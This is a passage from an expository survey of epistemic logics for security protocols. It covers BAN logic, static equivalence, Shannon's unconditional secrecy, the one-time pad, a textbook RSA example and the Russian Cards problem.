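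These results depend on assumptions about encryption. Lowe notes that the proof of safety does not cover some ways of encrypting long messages in blocks, which let someone split {m1 · m2}_k into {m1}_k and {m2}_k without the key. In an algorithmic model, the analyst would add this ability as a line in Eve's algorithm and would then have to examine the protocol again. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) have since proved that the repaired protocol withstands arbitrary active attacks if the implementation uses standard, provably secure encryption methods.

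### Does the framework find attacks?

The Needham-Schroeder protocol had been published for 17 years when Lowe broke it. By then, a well-known paper by Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Roger Needham had proved it correct in a logic of belief. Lowe calls this proof incorrect. Pucella recovers its conclusions when the adversary is an outsider, which suggests that the problem was an unstated assumption about the adversary. Halpern and Pucella also say that earlier analysts had always assumed the adversary was an outsider.

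Algorithmic knowledge may not have helped. The framework includes no method of searching for attacks and no guidance to model Eve as an insider. Lowe's guessing adversary and the insider attack both originated outside the framework, and Halpern and Pucella described them afterwards. Their description is also incomplete, since Pucella writes in his thesis that the insider attack "can certainly be captured in our framework" but does not work it out.

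Halpern and Pucella reply that finding new attacks and defining new adversaries are difficult problems, separate from the one their framework addresses. They offer the framework as a common language in which analysts can describe and compare known attacks and state exactly what a protocol should guarantee and against whom. They add that a program can check a protocol against an adversary only after someone has specified what the adversary can do.

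The reply is partly right. Lowe's attack needs only the Dolev-Yao algorithm and an insider, so the framework can express it. An analyst using the framework in 1990 might still have assumed that the adversary was an outsider, but would have had to write that assumption down as a condition on the system, where a critic could have questioned it. The framework does not replace a search, however, because a proof of ¬X_E has_E(n_B) covers only one algorithm and does not rule out an attack by an adversary with a better one that the analyst has not thought of.

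The framework's generality also makes it harder to check protocols automatically. Tools that describe the adversary by rules or equations need procedures that always give an answer, and much research has gone into finding equations for which such procedures exist. Halpern and Pucella's framework lets Eve use any algorithm, including one that only approximates the right answer. Pucella does not expect anyone to develop a general automatic method for checking protocols against arbitrary knowledge algorithms, and looks instead to methods for restricted ones, such as the Dolev-Yao algorithm with random guessing.

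### How many agents are enough?

The other criticism is that the model has a fixed, finite number of agents, whereas real networks can have any number of users. Halpern and Pucella concede this and say that other logics based on multiagent systems share the limitation. They add that process calculi, which describe protocols as interacting programs, can handle any number of agents. The model can still represent any number of sessions, because a modeller can label each action with its session.

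The limitation matters because an attack may need more participants than the model contains. Lowe's attack needs an initiator, a responder and someone the initiator is willing to contact. In a model with only Alice, Bob and an outsider, the attack cannot occur.

For particular protocols, an analyst can prove that checking a small number of agents is enough. Lowe does this for the repaired protocol by showing that an attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on the small system that FDR had checked. Suppose Eve wants to pose as Bob to Alice. She has to answer {n_A · A}_kB with a message that contains n_A, but she cannot open Alice's message, so she can only replay it to Bob in another session and use his reply. That session requires no further information from anyone else, so the attack needs only two sessions, and FDR would have found it.

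Suppose instead that Eve wants to deceive Bob by posing as Alice. She has to return n_B, which Bob has sent in {n_A · n_B · B}_kA, and again she cannot open the message. So she has to replay it to Alice, who accepts it only if Alice is expecting a reply from Bob. But then Alice is running the protocol with Bob, and he is not deceived.

Additional adversaries do not help either. In any attack by several adversaries, one can replace all their names, keys and nonces with those of a single adversary. The honest agents follow the same steps whatever values they receive, so the attack still works.

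For this protocol, a model with Alice, Bob and Eve covers networks of any size. The proof relies on three features of the protocol: nobody can mistake the encrypted part of one message for that of another, the adversary learns no new keys during a session, and all sessions have the same form. A protocol that hands out session keys lacks the second feature, so it would need a different argument.

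## Describing an adversary by the messages it cannot tell apart

An analyst can also model Eve without giving her an algorithm. Many logics for protocols keep a single knowledge operator, K, and change which local states count as the same for an agent. For example, {17}_k and {58}_k may count as the same for Eve if she lacks the key. The hard part is deciding which states should count as the same, because a relation that is too fine lets Eve read ciphertexts without keys, while one that is too coarse leaves out comparisons she could easily make.

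### BAN logic and its idealised protocols

This approach grew out of BAN logic, which Burrows, Abadi and Needham published in 1990 in *A Logic of Authentication*. It is the logic of belief in which they proved the Needham-Schroeder protocol correct before Lowe broke it. Its formulas describe what honest agents come to believe during a protocol:

- *A believes F*: A acts as though F is true, though it may be false.
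- *A sees m*: A has received m and can read it, if necessary after decrypting it.
- *A said m*: A sent m at some time.
- *A controls F*: A is an authority on whether F is true.
- *fresh(m)*: nobody sent m before the current execution began.

A further formula states that k is a good key for two agents. Pucella illustrates the rules with a protocol in which Alice sends Bob a secret m. Bob first sends her a nonce n_B, and she replies with {m · n_B}_k, where k is a key that they share. To use BAN logic, the analyst first rewrites this reply in an idealised form, as the statement "m is a secret between Alice and Bob" joined to n_B and encrypted with k. Bob then acquires the following beliefs:

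| Bob believes that | Reason |
|---|---|
| Alice said that m is their secret | Bob did not encrypt the message, and he believes that only Alice shares k with him |
| The message is fresh | It contains n_B, which Bob has just chosen |
| Alice believes that m is their secret | The rules assume that agents believe what they have recently said |
| m is their secret | Bob regards Alice as an authority on this |

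The weak point is the idealisation. Alice's bit string contains only m and n_B. The analyst adds the statement that m is a secret, based on a guess about what Alice means by sending the string. Another analyst might idealise the message differently and reach different conclusions. The rules also work directly on the list of idealised messages, without a model of the protocol's executions or of an attacker. The only sign of a possible attack is that the analyst cannot derive some desired belief.

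The original semantics of BAN logic did little to connect proofs to real executions. It gave each agent a set of formulas and counted a formula as believed if it was in the set, which is the list approach to explicit knowledge. In *A semantics for BAN logic*, Bleeker and Meertens complain that several of the logic's assumptions are implicit and that its semantics is described only briefly and informally.

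### One blank for every unreadable message

Abadi and Tuttle's *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication* (1991) interprets the logic's formulas in a system of runs. Each agent's local state contains its history and its keys. An agent sees m if it has received a message containing m and its keys open every encryption around m, so "sees" is much the same as explicit possession for a Dolev-Yao agent. Belief is a variant of K.

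Abadi and Tuttle's first change is to replace every message that the agent cannot decrypt with a blank, □, before comparing two local states. In the four-point system, Eve's history is then intercept(□) whether the nonce is 17 or 58. She considers both nonces possible, so K_E has_E(17) is false.

The second change limits the runs the agent considers to "good" ones, in which its initial assumptions are true. Without this restriction, Bob could never believe that k is a good key, because in some run an attacker happens to guess k and starts using it. The actual run may not be a good one, so an agent's beliefs can be false.

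Hiding matches possession only if the system contains enough different runs. Pucella requires that for every ciphertext an agent cannot open, there is another state in which the agent holds a ciphertext with different content and a different key. If Alice always picks 17, Eve still knows that the blank contains 17. This is reasonable because K assumes she knows the protocol.

Two other consequences are less reasonable. Suppose Alice sends either {17}_k twice or {17}_k and then {58}_k. Eve can see whether the two strings are equal, but hiding turns her history into two identical blanks in both cases.

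The other problem affects honest agents. In a simplified version of the Kerberos login system, a server sends Alice a session key and a "ticket", which is the same key encrypted for Bob. The server encrypts both with a key that only it and Alice use. Alice forwards the ticket to Bob without being able to read it. By BAN's rule, she should believe that the server said the ticket, because it arrived under their shared key. With blanks, however, she considers runs possible in which the ticket is a different ciphertext and the server never said the actual one, so she lacks the belief that the rule gives her.

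Abadi and Tuttle claimed that their semantics made the rule valid. Halpern, van der Meyden and Pucella (2017), in *An Epistemic Foundation for Authentication Logics*, credit Paul Syverson and Paul van Oorschot with noticing that the rule fails for nested encryption of this kind.

### Blanks that an agent can compare

SVO, Syverson and van Oorschot's successor to BAN logic, represents unreadable content by stars with different labels. The same star stands for the same content wherever it occurs, so an agent can recognise a ciphertext it has seen before.

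The labels should record only which blanks within one history are equal. Pucella suggests a separate token for each combination of message and key. If the analyst compares those tokens literally from one state to another, Eve can again tell the two states apart, because the token for {17}_k differs from the token for {58}_k. The analyst can instead, for example, number the blanks in order of first appearance. A single unreadable ciphertext is then always □1, two copies of it are □1, □1, and two different ciphertexts are □1, □2.

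### A yes-or-no vote

Numbered blanks still fail in a simple case. Bob runs a ballot and publishes his public key k_B and a ballot paper, yes · no. Alice encrypts her vote with k_B and sends it to him. The encryption is deterministic, so encrypting the same word with the same key always gives the same ciphertext. Eve copies Alice's message and wants to know how she voted.

Explicit possession does not describe what Eve learns. She has both words from the ballot paper, so X_E has_E(yes) and X_E has_E(no) are true whichever way Alice votes. Numbered blanks wrongly imply that Eve cannot tell how Alice voted, since her history contains the single blank □1 in either case. She can encrypt "yes" with k_B and compare the result with Alice's message. Alice voted yes if the two match and no otherwise.

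Abadi and Cortier (2006), in *Deciding knowledge in security protocols under equational theories*, define two notions that separate what Eve can extract from what she can tell apart. They represent her information as a frame, a list of the messages she has obtained, each with a label, together with a note of which values others generated in secret. In the vote, the labels are

x1 = k_B, x2 = {yes}_k_B

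if Alice votes yes, and the same with {no}_k_B if she votes no. Bob's private key is secret, and the words "yes" and "no" are public.

A recipe is an expression that Eve can evaluate. It combines labels, public values and functions such as encryption, but contains no secret values. The two notions are:

- A message m is deducible from a frame if some recipe gives m.
- Two frames are statically equivalent if they have the same labels and any two recipes that give equal results in one frame also give equal results in the other.

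Eve can deduce the same messages from either voting frame, because she can build both ciphertexts from public values. But the frames are not statically equivalent, since the recipes enc(yes, x1) and x2 give equal results if Alice voted yes and different results if she voted no.

The usual remedy is randomised encryption. In the notation of *Relating two standard notions of secrecy* (2007), encryption takes a third input r, a random value that the sender picks anew for each encryption. Eve does not know r, so none of her recipes reproduces Alice's ciphertext. The two voting frames are then statically equivalent, as long as the equations give her no other way to test a ciphertext.

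The table compares four ways of deciding whether two states look the same to Eve. The last row gives what she can really do, without the key k or Bob's private key:

| Eve's states count as the same if | {17}_k or {58}_k | {17}_k twice, or {17}_k and {58}_k | {yes}_k_B or {no}_k_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| her histories are identical | Different | Different | Different |
| they are identical after blanking | Same | Same | Same |
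| they are identical with numbered blanks | Same | Different | Same |
| her frames are statically equivalent | Same | Different | Different |
| *What Eve can tell* | *Same* | *Different* | *Different* |

Static equivalence also covers guessing attacks, and *YAPA* (2010) describes it as important for them. In the login protocol, Eve has x1 = n_s and x2 = {n_s}_pA. In one frame x3 is the password p_A, and in the other it is an unrelated fresh value. The test enc(x1, x3) = x2 succeeds only for the password, so the two frames are not equivalent and Eve can confirm a correct guess. Lowe's definition uses the same check.

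The equivalence is "static" because it concerns messages that Eve already has. An active adversary can also compare how agents react to the messages it sends. Trace equivalence, the subject of *Trace Equivalence and Epistemic Logic to Express Security Properties* (2019), extends the comparison to whole executions. That thesis gives a logic for the adversary's knowledge only and leaves a version for the other agents to later work.

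### Equations and decidability

Equations between functions determine which recipes give equal results. For shared-key encryption, the main one is dec(enc(x, y), y) = x. Exclusive-or, written ⊕, which compares two bit strings and gives 1 wherever they differ, satisfies

x ⊕ x = 0 and x ⊕ 0 = x,

and the order and grouping of the terms do not matter. If Eve intercepts a ⊕ b and b ⊕ c, she can combine them to get a ⊕ c, because the two copies of b cancel. The Dolev-Yao rules for splitting and decrypting do not cover this step. An analyst who works with equations only has to add the ones for ⊕ and can leave the definitions of deducibility and static equivalence unchanged. *Symbolic Parallel Composition for Multi-language Protocol Verification* (2025) uses attacker rules of the same form. The attacker knows the messages it has received and all public names, can apply functions to what it knows,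 and knows every term that the equations make equal to a known one.

This generality allows equations that make deducibility undecidable, even when a computer can always check whether two given expressions are equal. Abadi and Cortier prove this with the Post correspondence problem, which no algorithm solves in general. The problem is to decide, for a given list of pairs of words, whether copies of some of the pairs can be lined up so that the first words spell the same string as the second words. In the proof, Eve receives the pairs sealed with a key k. She can join sealed pairs end to end, and a special function reveals k if the two halves of a sealed pair are the same. She can therefore deduce k exactly when the problem has a solution.

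Static equivalence is at least as hard to decide as deducibility. To test whether Eve can deduce m, we can add a one-way function h, which satisfies no equations, and extend her frame in two ways, once with h(m) and once with a fresh secret value. If Eve can deduce m, she can compute h(m) herself and tell the two frames apart. If she cannot deduce m, h(m) looks random to her, and the two frames are statically equivalent.

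The reverse does not hold. Abadi and Cortier describe equations for which deducibility is decidable but static equivalence is not. In their construction, each message includes the number of steps taken to produce it. A computer can therefore check whether Eve can deduce a message by trying only recipes with that number of steps, but comparing two frames involves recipes of every length.

For many common operations, a computer can decide both questions in polynomial time. Abadi and Cortier prove this for equations that form a convergent subterm theory. Applied from left to right, each equation must replace an expression with a constant or a smaller part of that expression, and repeated simplification must always end in the same result, whatever the order of the steps. The standard equations for pairing, encryption, decryption and digital signatures meet these conditions.

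The procedure works in two stages. Suppose Eve has x = enc(s, k) and y = k. The first stage collects the parts of her messages that she can deduce, with a recipe for each. Here it adds s, with the recipe dec(x, y). The second stage finds a finite set of short equations that hold in the frame and from which all its other equalities follow. In the example, one equation is enough:

enc(dec(x, y), y) = x

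An equation can express, for example, that Eve can decrypt the first message with the second and re-encrypt the result to recover the first message. Two frames are statically equivalent if each satisfies the other's short equations. Checking this takes polynomial time but can be slow. For pairing and shared-key encryption, the bound on the time to decide deducibility grows with the seventh power of the frame's size, though Abadi and Cortier expect that a much better bound is possible.

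Exclusive-or is not a subterm theory, because its equations allow terms to be reordered and regrouped. Abadi and Cortier therefore prove a second result under more general conditions, which cover exclusive-or, blind signatures and homomorphic encryption. In homomorphic encryption, the encryption of a pair equals the pair of the encryptions. Both questions remain decidable under these conditions, but the result gives no polynomial bound, and an analyst has to prove that each new set of equations meets the conditions. *Computing Knowledge in Equational Extensions of Subterm Convergent Theories* later extended decision procedures of this kind to subterm systems combined with equations such as commutativity.

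A small example with addition shows how much Eve can test without extracting anything. Let n1, n2 and n3 be secret, and suppose she has

x1 = 3n1 + 2n2 + 4n3, x2 = n2 + 3n3, x3 = n1 + 2n3, x4 = 3n2 + n3.

If Eve can only add, not subtract, she cannot deduce any of the three secrets. But she can check that x1 + x2 = 3x3 + x4, since both sides equal 3n1 + 3n2 + 7n3. Any frame with unrelated numbers would fail this test, and Abadi and Cortier show that it is enough to identify the frames equivalent to hers.

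### Matching ciphertexts across states

Cohen and Dam, in *A Complete Axiomatization of Knowledge and Cryptography* (2007), turn static equivalence into a semantics for K. Two states look alike to an agent if some one-to-one matching ρ of messages to messages satisfies two conditions:

- ρ turns each message the agent holds in the first state into the message it holds in the same place in the second;
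- ρ respects computation, so if the agent can deduce m and k, then ρ({m}_k) is the encryption of ρ(m) with ρ(k).

Suppose Eve holds {17}_k in one state and {58}_k in another, and has neither key nor nonce. Then ρ can match the two ciphertexts, and the states look alike to her. In the vote example, however, Eve can deduce both "yes" and k_B. ρ must leave "yes" unchanged because it is public, and k_B unchanged because she has the same key in both states. By the second condition, ρ then also leaves {yes}_k_B unchanged, so it cannot match that ciphertext to {no}_k_B. Cohen and Dam prove that such a matching exists exactly when the agent's messages are statically equivalent, as long as there are always infinitely many messages that the agent cannot deduce.

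The matching also changes what it means to know something about a ciphertext. Let x be the ciphertext Eve intercepted. K_E("x contains 17") is true only if the message matched to x contains 17 in every state that looks the same to Eve. In the second state above, that message is {58}_k, so Eve does not know that x contains 17. But she does know that she has received x, because in each of these states she has received the message matched to x. Philosophers call this knowledge *de re*, or about the thing itself, and contrast it with knowledge *de dicto*, which depends on how the thing is described. Eve lacks the *de dicto* knowledge that she received "17 encrypted with k".

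This solves the problem with the Kerberos ticket. Alice can believe of the ticket she holds that the server said it, without knowing what it contains. Cohen and Dam use the same idea to translate BAN logic's belief operator into their logic, where they derive BAN's rule about encrypted messages.

Their logic has the usual laws for K and for statements with "all" and "some", plus axioms that connect knowledge with cryptography. Under two of these axioms, if an agent can deduce x, and y = f(x) for a function f that is easy to compute, then the agent knows that y = f(x) and can deduce y. Under another, anything an agent knows about messages it cannot deduce must also be true of any other messages it cannot deduce that have the same pattern of equalities. For example, Eve cannot know that one unreadable nonce is larger than another, since the reverse would then also have to be true.

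Cohen and Dam prove that the axioms are complete for systems in which there are always at least two messages that an agent cannot deduce. However, a computer cannot simply apply the axioms, because they include every true equation and inequality between messages, and one rule has infinitely many premises. The logic also describes only single states, so it cannot express how knowledge changes during a protocol.

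Possession needs no separate operator. If h is a one-way hash function, an agent can deduce x exactly when there is some y such that the agent knows y = h(x). Only someone who has x can tell which string is its hash. Abadi and Cortier use the same device to reduce deducibility to static equivalence.

### BAN logic from knowledge, time and probability

Halpern and colleagues solve the same problem without changing the definition of K. They distinguish the string that travels over the network from the structured message it encodes. Each run fixes which string encodes which message, and the system includes "impossible" runs in which the encoding differs from the mathematically correct one. When Eve intercepts a string, she knows which string it is, but she also considers possible some runs in which it encodes {58}_k and others in which it encodes no message. Her local state is the same in all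 of these runs, so under the standard definition she does not know the nonce.

Halpern and colleagues limit this confusion to what agents cannot compute. If an agent has a message and a key, the message encrypted with that key is the same string in every run the agent considers possible. In the vote, Eve therefore knows which string encodes {yes}_k_B and learns Alice's vote by comparing strings.

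They then rebuild BAN's vocabulary from ordinary operators for knowledge, time and probability, plus a formula extract_i(m), which means that agent i can extract m from its information:

| BAN formula | Translation |
|---|---|
| i sees m | i knows that it can extract m |
| i said m | i once sent a string that it knew to contain the string for m |
| i believes F | i knows that, with probability 1, F is true if the run is good, and does not know that good runs have probability 0 |
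| i controls F | F is true exactly when i believes it |
| m is fresh | nobody sent a string containing m until recently |
| k is a good key for i and j | i and j can extract k, and nobody else can |

The last line does not suit protocols with a key server, because the server also has the key. The analyst can write a different translation for these protocols, and Halpern and colleagues take this flexibility as evidence that "good key" should not be a basic notion.

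Halpern and colleagues prove that the translated BAN rules are valid in systems where agents have Dolev-Yao abilities and no prior information beyond public keys, their own keys and nonces, and a few guesses. Some rules also require agents to be honest. BAN logic had left these conditions implicit. As they point out, validity alone proves little, since a translation that turned every formula into "true" would also make all the rules valid. A stronger reason to prefer their version is that the analyst applies it to the runs that a protocol generates, so idealisation is unnecessary.

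Their use of time and probability also lets an analyst state separately that a nonce is fresh, a fact about time, and that it is unpredictable, a fact about the probabilities of the agents' choices.

The adversary's nonrandom choices, such as whom to attack, have no probabilities in this model. Halpern and colleagues group the runs by these choices and assign probabilities only within each group. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) takes a similar approach in a logic for randomised protocols. In that logic, an agent's knowledge comes from an indistinguishability relation, and the probability of a fact depends on the adversary's behaviour, not on the agents' own estimates.

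### What each approach leaves out

Hiding limits what an agent knows about messages it cannot read, but not what it can work out from data it can read. Eve can read the number N in Bob's public key, so hiding does not replace it with a blank, and she still counts as knowing its factors.

Static equivalence is more careful, but it treats each computation as either possible or impossible for Eve, regardless of difficulty. Suppose N is the product of two secret primes and Eve's functions include multiplication but not factoring. She then has no recipe for either prime, even if N is 15. If the analyst adds a function that factors, she can factor every N, however large. The definition also allows recipes of any length, however long they would take Eve to carry out. To relate these symbolic results to real attackers, analysts have to compare them with computational indistinguishability, which accounts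 for running time.

Recent logics based on indistinguishability keep the same idealisation. *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (2026) studies agents who exchange secrets in calls, using a logic in which knowledge satisfies both of the laws behind logical omniscience. It proves that an agent holds the same secrets in any two states it cannot tell apart. The converse is not true in general, since Eve can deduce the same messages in two states of the vote and still tell them apart.

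*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* modifies the indistinguishability relation. One relation links worlds that the agent cannot tell apart with its information, and another links worlds that it cannot tell apart because it is unaware of something. To know a fact explicitly, the agent must be aware of it, and the fact must be true at every world the agent can reach by following the two relations in turn, any number of times. The agent can reach more worlds this way than with the first relation alone, so it can be aware of a fact and know it implicitly without knowing it explicitly. But the additional worlds represent concepts the agent lacks, not limits on its computation.

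Explicit possession has the opposite weakness. It can be based on an algorithm with realistic limits, but a list of the messages Eve can extract does not show which situations she can tell apart. Toninho and Caires (2011), in *A Spatial-Epistemic Logic for Reasoning about Security Protocols*, use K itself to mean that an agent can derive a message under a set of equations. Their logic can state directly that two agents can derive a value while the server that gave them their keys cannot. In the vote, however, Eve can derive "yes" and "no" in both cases, so their K does not capture anything she has learned.

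This is a limitation of possession formulas, and an analyst can avoid it within algorithmic knowledge. Eve's algorithm could take the formula "Alice voted yes", encrypt "yes" with k_B, and answer "Yes" if the result equals Alice's message. X_E would then hold for the vote itself. But the analyst has to think of this comparison and add it to Eve's algorithm, whereas static equivalence covers every test that the chosen functions allow. Static equivalence is therefore the safer starting point for a claim that votes stay private.

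Cohen and Dam object to explicit knowledge for a different reason. They argue that it abandons possible worlds, loses many useful laws of knowledge, and describes how agents extract information in a very syntactic way. Keeping a single operator makes some claims easier to state. "Bob knows that Eve does not know how Alice voted" is K_B ¬K_E applied to the vote, with the same laws for both agents. But under the laws of K, Eve also knows the factors of N, so an analyst who wants to account for limits on computing power has to give up some of those laws. And once K_E ignores what Eve cannot decrypt, it no longer expresses what her information determines. To describe an adversary with unlimited computing power, the analyst then needs a second relation, the original one based on identical local states.

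## Adversaries with unlimited computing power

Suppose Eve can carry out any computation, however long it takes. If a protocol has finitely many runs, she can check them all, discard those that do not fit her local state, and find what the remaining runs have in common. She can therefore work out everything her information determines, so implicit knowledge based on identical local states is the right measure of what she can learn.

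Claude Shannon analysed ciphers this way before epistemic logic existed. His *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) assumes that the enemy has unlimited time and manpower, and knows the cipher and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender chose. K_E likewise assumes that Eve knows the protocol, because she considers only runs that it allows. Cryptographers call a protocol unconditionally secure if it withstands an adversary with unlimited computing power. Landerreche and Fernández-Duque (2015) explain in *A case study in almost-perfect security for unconditionally secure communication* that the eavesdropper then lacks the information she would need to reconstruct the message.

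### The one-time pad

One of Shannon's examples is a cipher for a single vote. Write "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1, and let the key be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The ciphertext is the exclusive-or of the vote and the key:

| Vote | Ciphertext with key 0 | Ciphertext with key 1 |
|---|---|---|
| yes (0) | 0 | 1 |
| no (1) | 1 | 0 |

Bob has the same key, so he recovers the vote by taking the exclusive-or of the ciphertext and the key. This is a one-time pad for one bit. For longer messages, Alice and Bob need a fresh random key bit for every bit of the message.

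Suppose Alice votes yes with key 1, and Eve intercepts the ciphertext 1. Eve would have intercepted the same bit if Alice had voted no with key 0. She considers both cases possible, so she does not implicitly know how Alice voted. Trying both keys does not help, because one gives "yes" and the other "no". With a longer pad, trying every key would produce every message of the pad's length.

The drawback is the amount of key required. Shannon proves that a ciphertext can leave the probability of every message unchanged only if there are at least as many keys as messages. With any one key, different messages must give different ciphertexts, or Bob could not decrypt them. There are therefore at least as many ciphertexts as messages. Each message must also be able to produce each of these ciphertexts, or Eve could sometimes rule a message out. A single key turns a message into only one ciphertext,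 so a message needs a different key for each ciphertext.

### Using the same key twice

Suppose Alice votes in two ballots and encrypts both votes, v1 and v2, with the same key bit k. Eve intercepts c1 = v1 ⊕ k and c2 = v2 ⊕ k. When she takes the exclusive-or of the two ciphertexts, the key cancels:

c1 ⊕ c2 = (v1 ⊕ k) ⊕ (v2 ⊕ k) = v1 ⊕ v2.

If the ciphertexts are 1 and 0, Alice voted either yes then no, or no then yes. Eve implicitly knows that the votes differ, but she knows neither vote. If Alice later reveals one of them, Eve will know the other too. Shannon's bound implies that some leak must occur, since there are four possible pairs of votes and only two keys.

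Longer messages usually reveal more, because few strings of letters make sense. Shannon illustrates this with a Caesar cipher, which uses one key for the whole message, shifting every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet. The message, picked at random from a book, begins CREAS (from "increases"). After intercepting one letter, Eve can judge only by how common each letter is in English. After four letters, two readings remain, the correct CREA with probability 0.37 and the incorrect PERN with probability 0.63. After five letters, only CREAS remains.

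From then on Eve implicitly knows the message, provided Alice sends only English text in every run of the system. If Alice might send any string of letters, all 26 readings remain possible no matter how many letters Eve intercepts.

### A small RSA example

Bob publishes an RSA key with modulus 3233 and exponent 17. To send him a number m smaller than 3233, Alice raises m to the 17th power, divides by 3233 and sends the remainder. For m = 65, the remainder is 2790. This is textbook RSA, without the random padding that real systems add.

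Eve has Bob's public key, 3233 and 17, and the ciphertext 2790. Only the message 65 encrypts to 2790, because Bob's private key correctly decrypts every number below 3233, which would be impossible if two of them had the same ciphertext. The message is therefore 65 at every point where Eve has this local state, so she implicitly knows it. She can find it by encrypting 0, 1, 2 and so on until she gets 2790 on the 66th attempt, or by factoring 3233 into 53 × 61 and computing Bob's private key.

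A larger modulus makes both methods slower, but neither it nor random padding changes what Eve implicitly knows. In any public-key cipher that always decrypts correctly, a ciphertext made with a given public key can come from only one message, or Bob could not tell which one Alice meant. Eve has the public key, so her information determines the message. Public-key ciphers can therefore protect a message only from adversaries whose computing time is limited. With the one-time pad, Eve does not know which key Alice used, and different keys decrypt the ciphertext to different messages.

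### Bits and symbols

The result for the one-time pad depends on representing messages as bits. The symbolic messages of the earlier sections give a different answer:

| Vote and key | Symbolic message | Bit |
|---|---|---|
| yes, key 0 | {yes}_0 | 0 |
| yes, key 1 | {yes}_1 | 1 |
| no, key 0 | {no}_0 | 1 |
| no, key 1 | {no}_1 | 0 |

If there are no collisions, the four symbolic messages are all different, so Eve implicitly knows the vote, just as she knew the intercepted nonce. But as bits, {yes}_1 and {no}_0 are the same message, and the pad hides the vote only because of such collisions. If a symbolic model compares local states literally, Eve knows the contents of every ciphertext, whatever the cipher. This happens to be right for RSA but is wrong for the one-time pad.

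An analyst who prefers symbolic messages can replace each padded message with a private channel, which delivers the message to Bob and reveals nothing about its content to anyone else. In *Preservation of Epistemic Properties in Security Protocol Implementations*, van der Meyden and Wilke prove when this is legitimate. They compare a protocol that uses private channels with a version that broadcasts the same messages encrypted, each under a fresh key. If every ciphertext could have come from any message under some key, the two versions satisfy the same formulas about what the agents know of the original protocol's data. If the cipher also leaves the probabilities of the messages unchanged, the two versions satisfy the same formulas about probability.

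The theorem covers only passive adversaries. An active Eve could flip the bit that Alice sends so that Bob reads the opposite vote, but Eve would still not know the original vote or the altered one.

### The Seven Hands protocol

Alice and Bob can sometimes keep a secret from Eve without sharing a key, even if she has unlimited computing power. In the Russian Cards problem, from the 2000 Moscow Mathematics Olympiad, Alice and Bob each draw three cards from a pack of seven, and Eve gets the last card. Alice and Bob want to tell each other their hands through public announcements, without letting Eve learn who holds any card but her own.

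Pucella describes a solution called the Seven Hands protocol. Number the cards 0 to 6, and suppose Alice has 0, 1 and 2, Bob has 3, 4 and 5, and Eve has 6. Alice labels the four cards she does not hold W, X, Y and Z at random. She then announces that her hand is one of seven, which she lists in any order:

- her real hand;
- her first card with W and X, or with Y and Z;
- her second card with W and Y, or with X and Z;
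- her third card with W and Z, or with X and Y.

If W, X, Y and Z are 3, 4, 5 and 6, the seven hands are

012, 034, 056, 135, 146, 236, 245.

Every hand except 012 contains a 3, a 4 or a 5. Bob holds those cards, so he knows that Alice has 012. He then announces that Eve has card 6, which lets Alice work out his hand.

Eve can rule out the three hands that contain her own card, 056, 146 and 236. That leaves 012, 034, 135 and 245, and each remaining card is in two of them:

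| Card | Hands that contain it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 012, 034 |
| 1 | 012, 135 |
| 2 | 012, 245 |
| 3 | 034, 135 |
| 4 | 034, 245 |
| 5 | 135, 245 |

Before the announcement, Eve knew that Alice held three of these six cards, so the probability that Alice had any given one was 1/2. It is still 1/2 after the announcement, and Bob's reply does not change it because he tells Eve only which card she holds.

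This calculation treats the four hands as equally likely, which is why Alice has to label the cards at random. Whatever hand she holds, her labelling leads to one of six sets of seven hands, each with probability 1/6. If she announced this particular set only when she held 012, Eve, who knows the protocol, would learn Alice's hand.

Pucella's statement that Eve learns nothing about the cards in Alice's or Bob's hand is true of each card separately, but not of the hand as a whole. Eve started with 20 possible hands for Alice and now has four. Swanson and Stinson (2012), in *Combinatorial Solutions Providing Improved Security for the Generalized Russian Cards Problem*, note that the eavesdropper gains partial information of this kind. For example, each of the four hands contains exactly one of the cards 0 and 5, so Eve implicitly knows that Alice has one and Bob has the other, but not who has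 which. If she later finds out who has card 0, she will also know who has card 5, just as she could infer one of Alice's votes from the other.

### Announcements that leak

Some announcements that look safe still reveal a player's cards. In an example from *The case of the hidden hand* (van Ditmarsch, 2004), Alice holds 0, 1 and 2 and announces "I have 0 or 1." Eve holds 6, so the announcement's literal meaning does not tell her which of the two cards Alice has. But if Alice had held 0 and not 1, then for all she knew Eve might have held 1, and the announcement would have told Eve that Alice had 0. Eve knows that Alice would not take that risk, so she concludes that Alice has both cards. Eve's implicit knowledge therefore depends on when the protocol lets Alice make an announcement, as well as on the announcement's literal meaning.

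Other announcements keep every card uncertain but change the odds. In another solution that van Ditmarsch discusses, Alice announces that her hand is one of only five: 012, 034, 056, 135 and 246. Eve, who has card 6, is left with 012, 034 and 135. She still does not know who has any of the other cards. But if the three hands are equally likely, the probability that Alice has each of cards 0, 1 and 3 has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, and for each of cards 2, 4 and 5 it has fallen to 1/3.

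Swanson and Stinson call a strategy weakly secure if Eve never becomes certain who holds a card she does not have, and perfectly secure if her probabilities for who holds each card also stay the same. The Seven Hands protocol is perfectly secure for single cards. The definitions also apply to sets of cards, and the protocol is not even weakly secure for pairs, because Eve's probability that Alice has both 0 and 5 falls from 1/5 to 0.

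The odds can shift a good deal in larger games. Landerreche and Fernández-Duque consider a pack of 49 cards, of which Alice has 7, Eve 5 and Bob the rest. Alice arranges the cards in a 7 × 7 grid so that her own form a line, and announces the arrangement. The grid wraps around at its edges and has 56 lines. Bob learns Alice's hand because it is the only line on which he holds no cards. In the worst case, Eve's five cards are all on one line, and she can rule out 36 lines. Of the other 20, seven pass through each of the two remaining cards on her line, and three pass through each card off it. The probability that Alice holds a given card is therefore 0.35 for each of those two cards and 0.15 for each card off the line. Before the announcement, it was about 0.16 for every card Eve does not hold. Landerreche and Fernández-Duque prove that Alice can make such changes as small as she likes if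 the numbers of cards are suitable.

### Secrecy as absence of knowledge

Halpern and O'Neill's *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* defines secrecy for any system of runs, whether or not the agents use ciphers. Alice maintains total secrecy with respect to Eve if, for every local state Eve can have and every local state Alice can have, the system contains a point at which Eve has the first and Alice has the second.

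A fact is local to Alice if it depends only on her local state. Halpern and O'Neill prove that Alice maintains total secrecy exactly when Eve never implicitly knows any fact local to Alice, apart from facts that are true at every point of the system.

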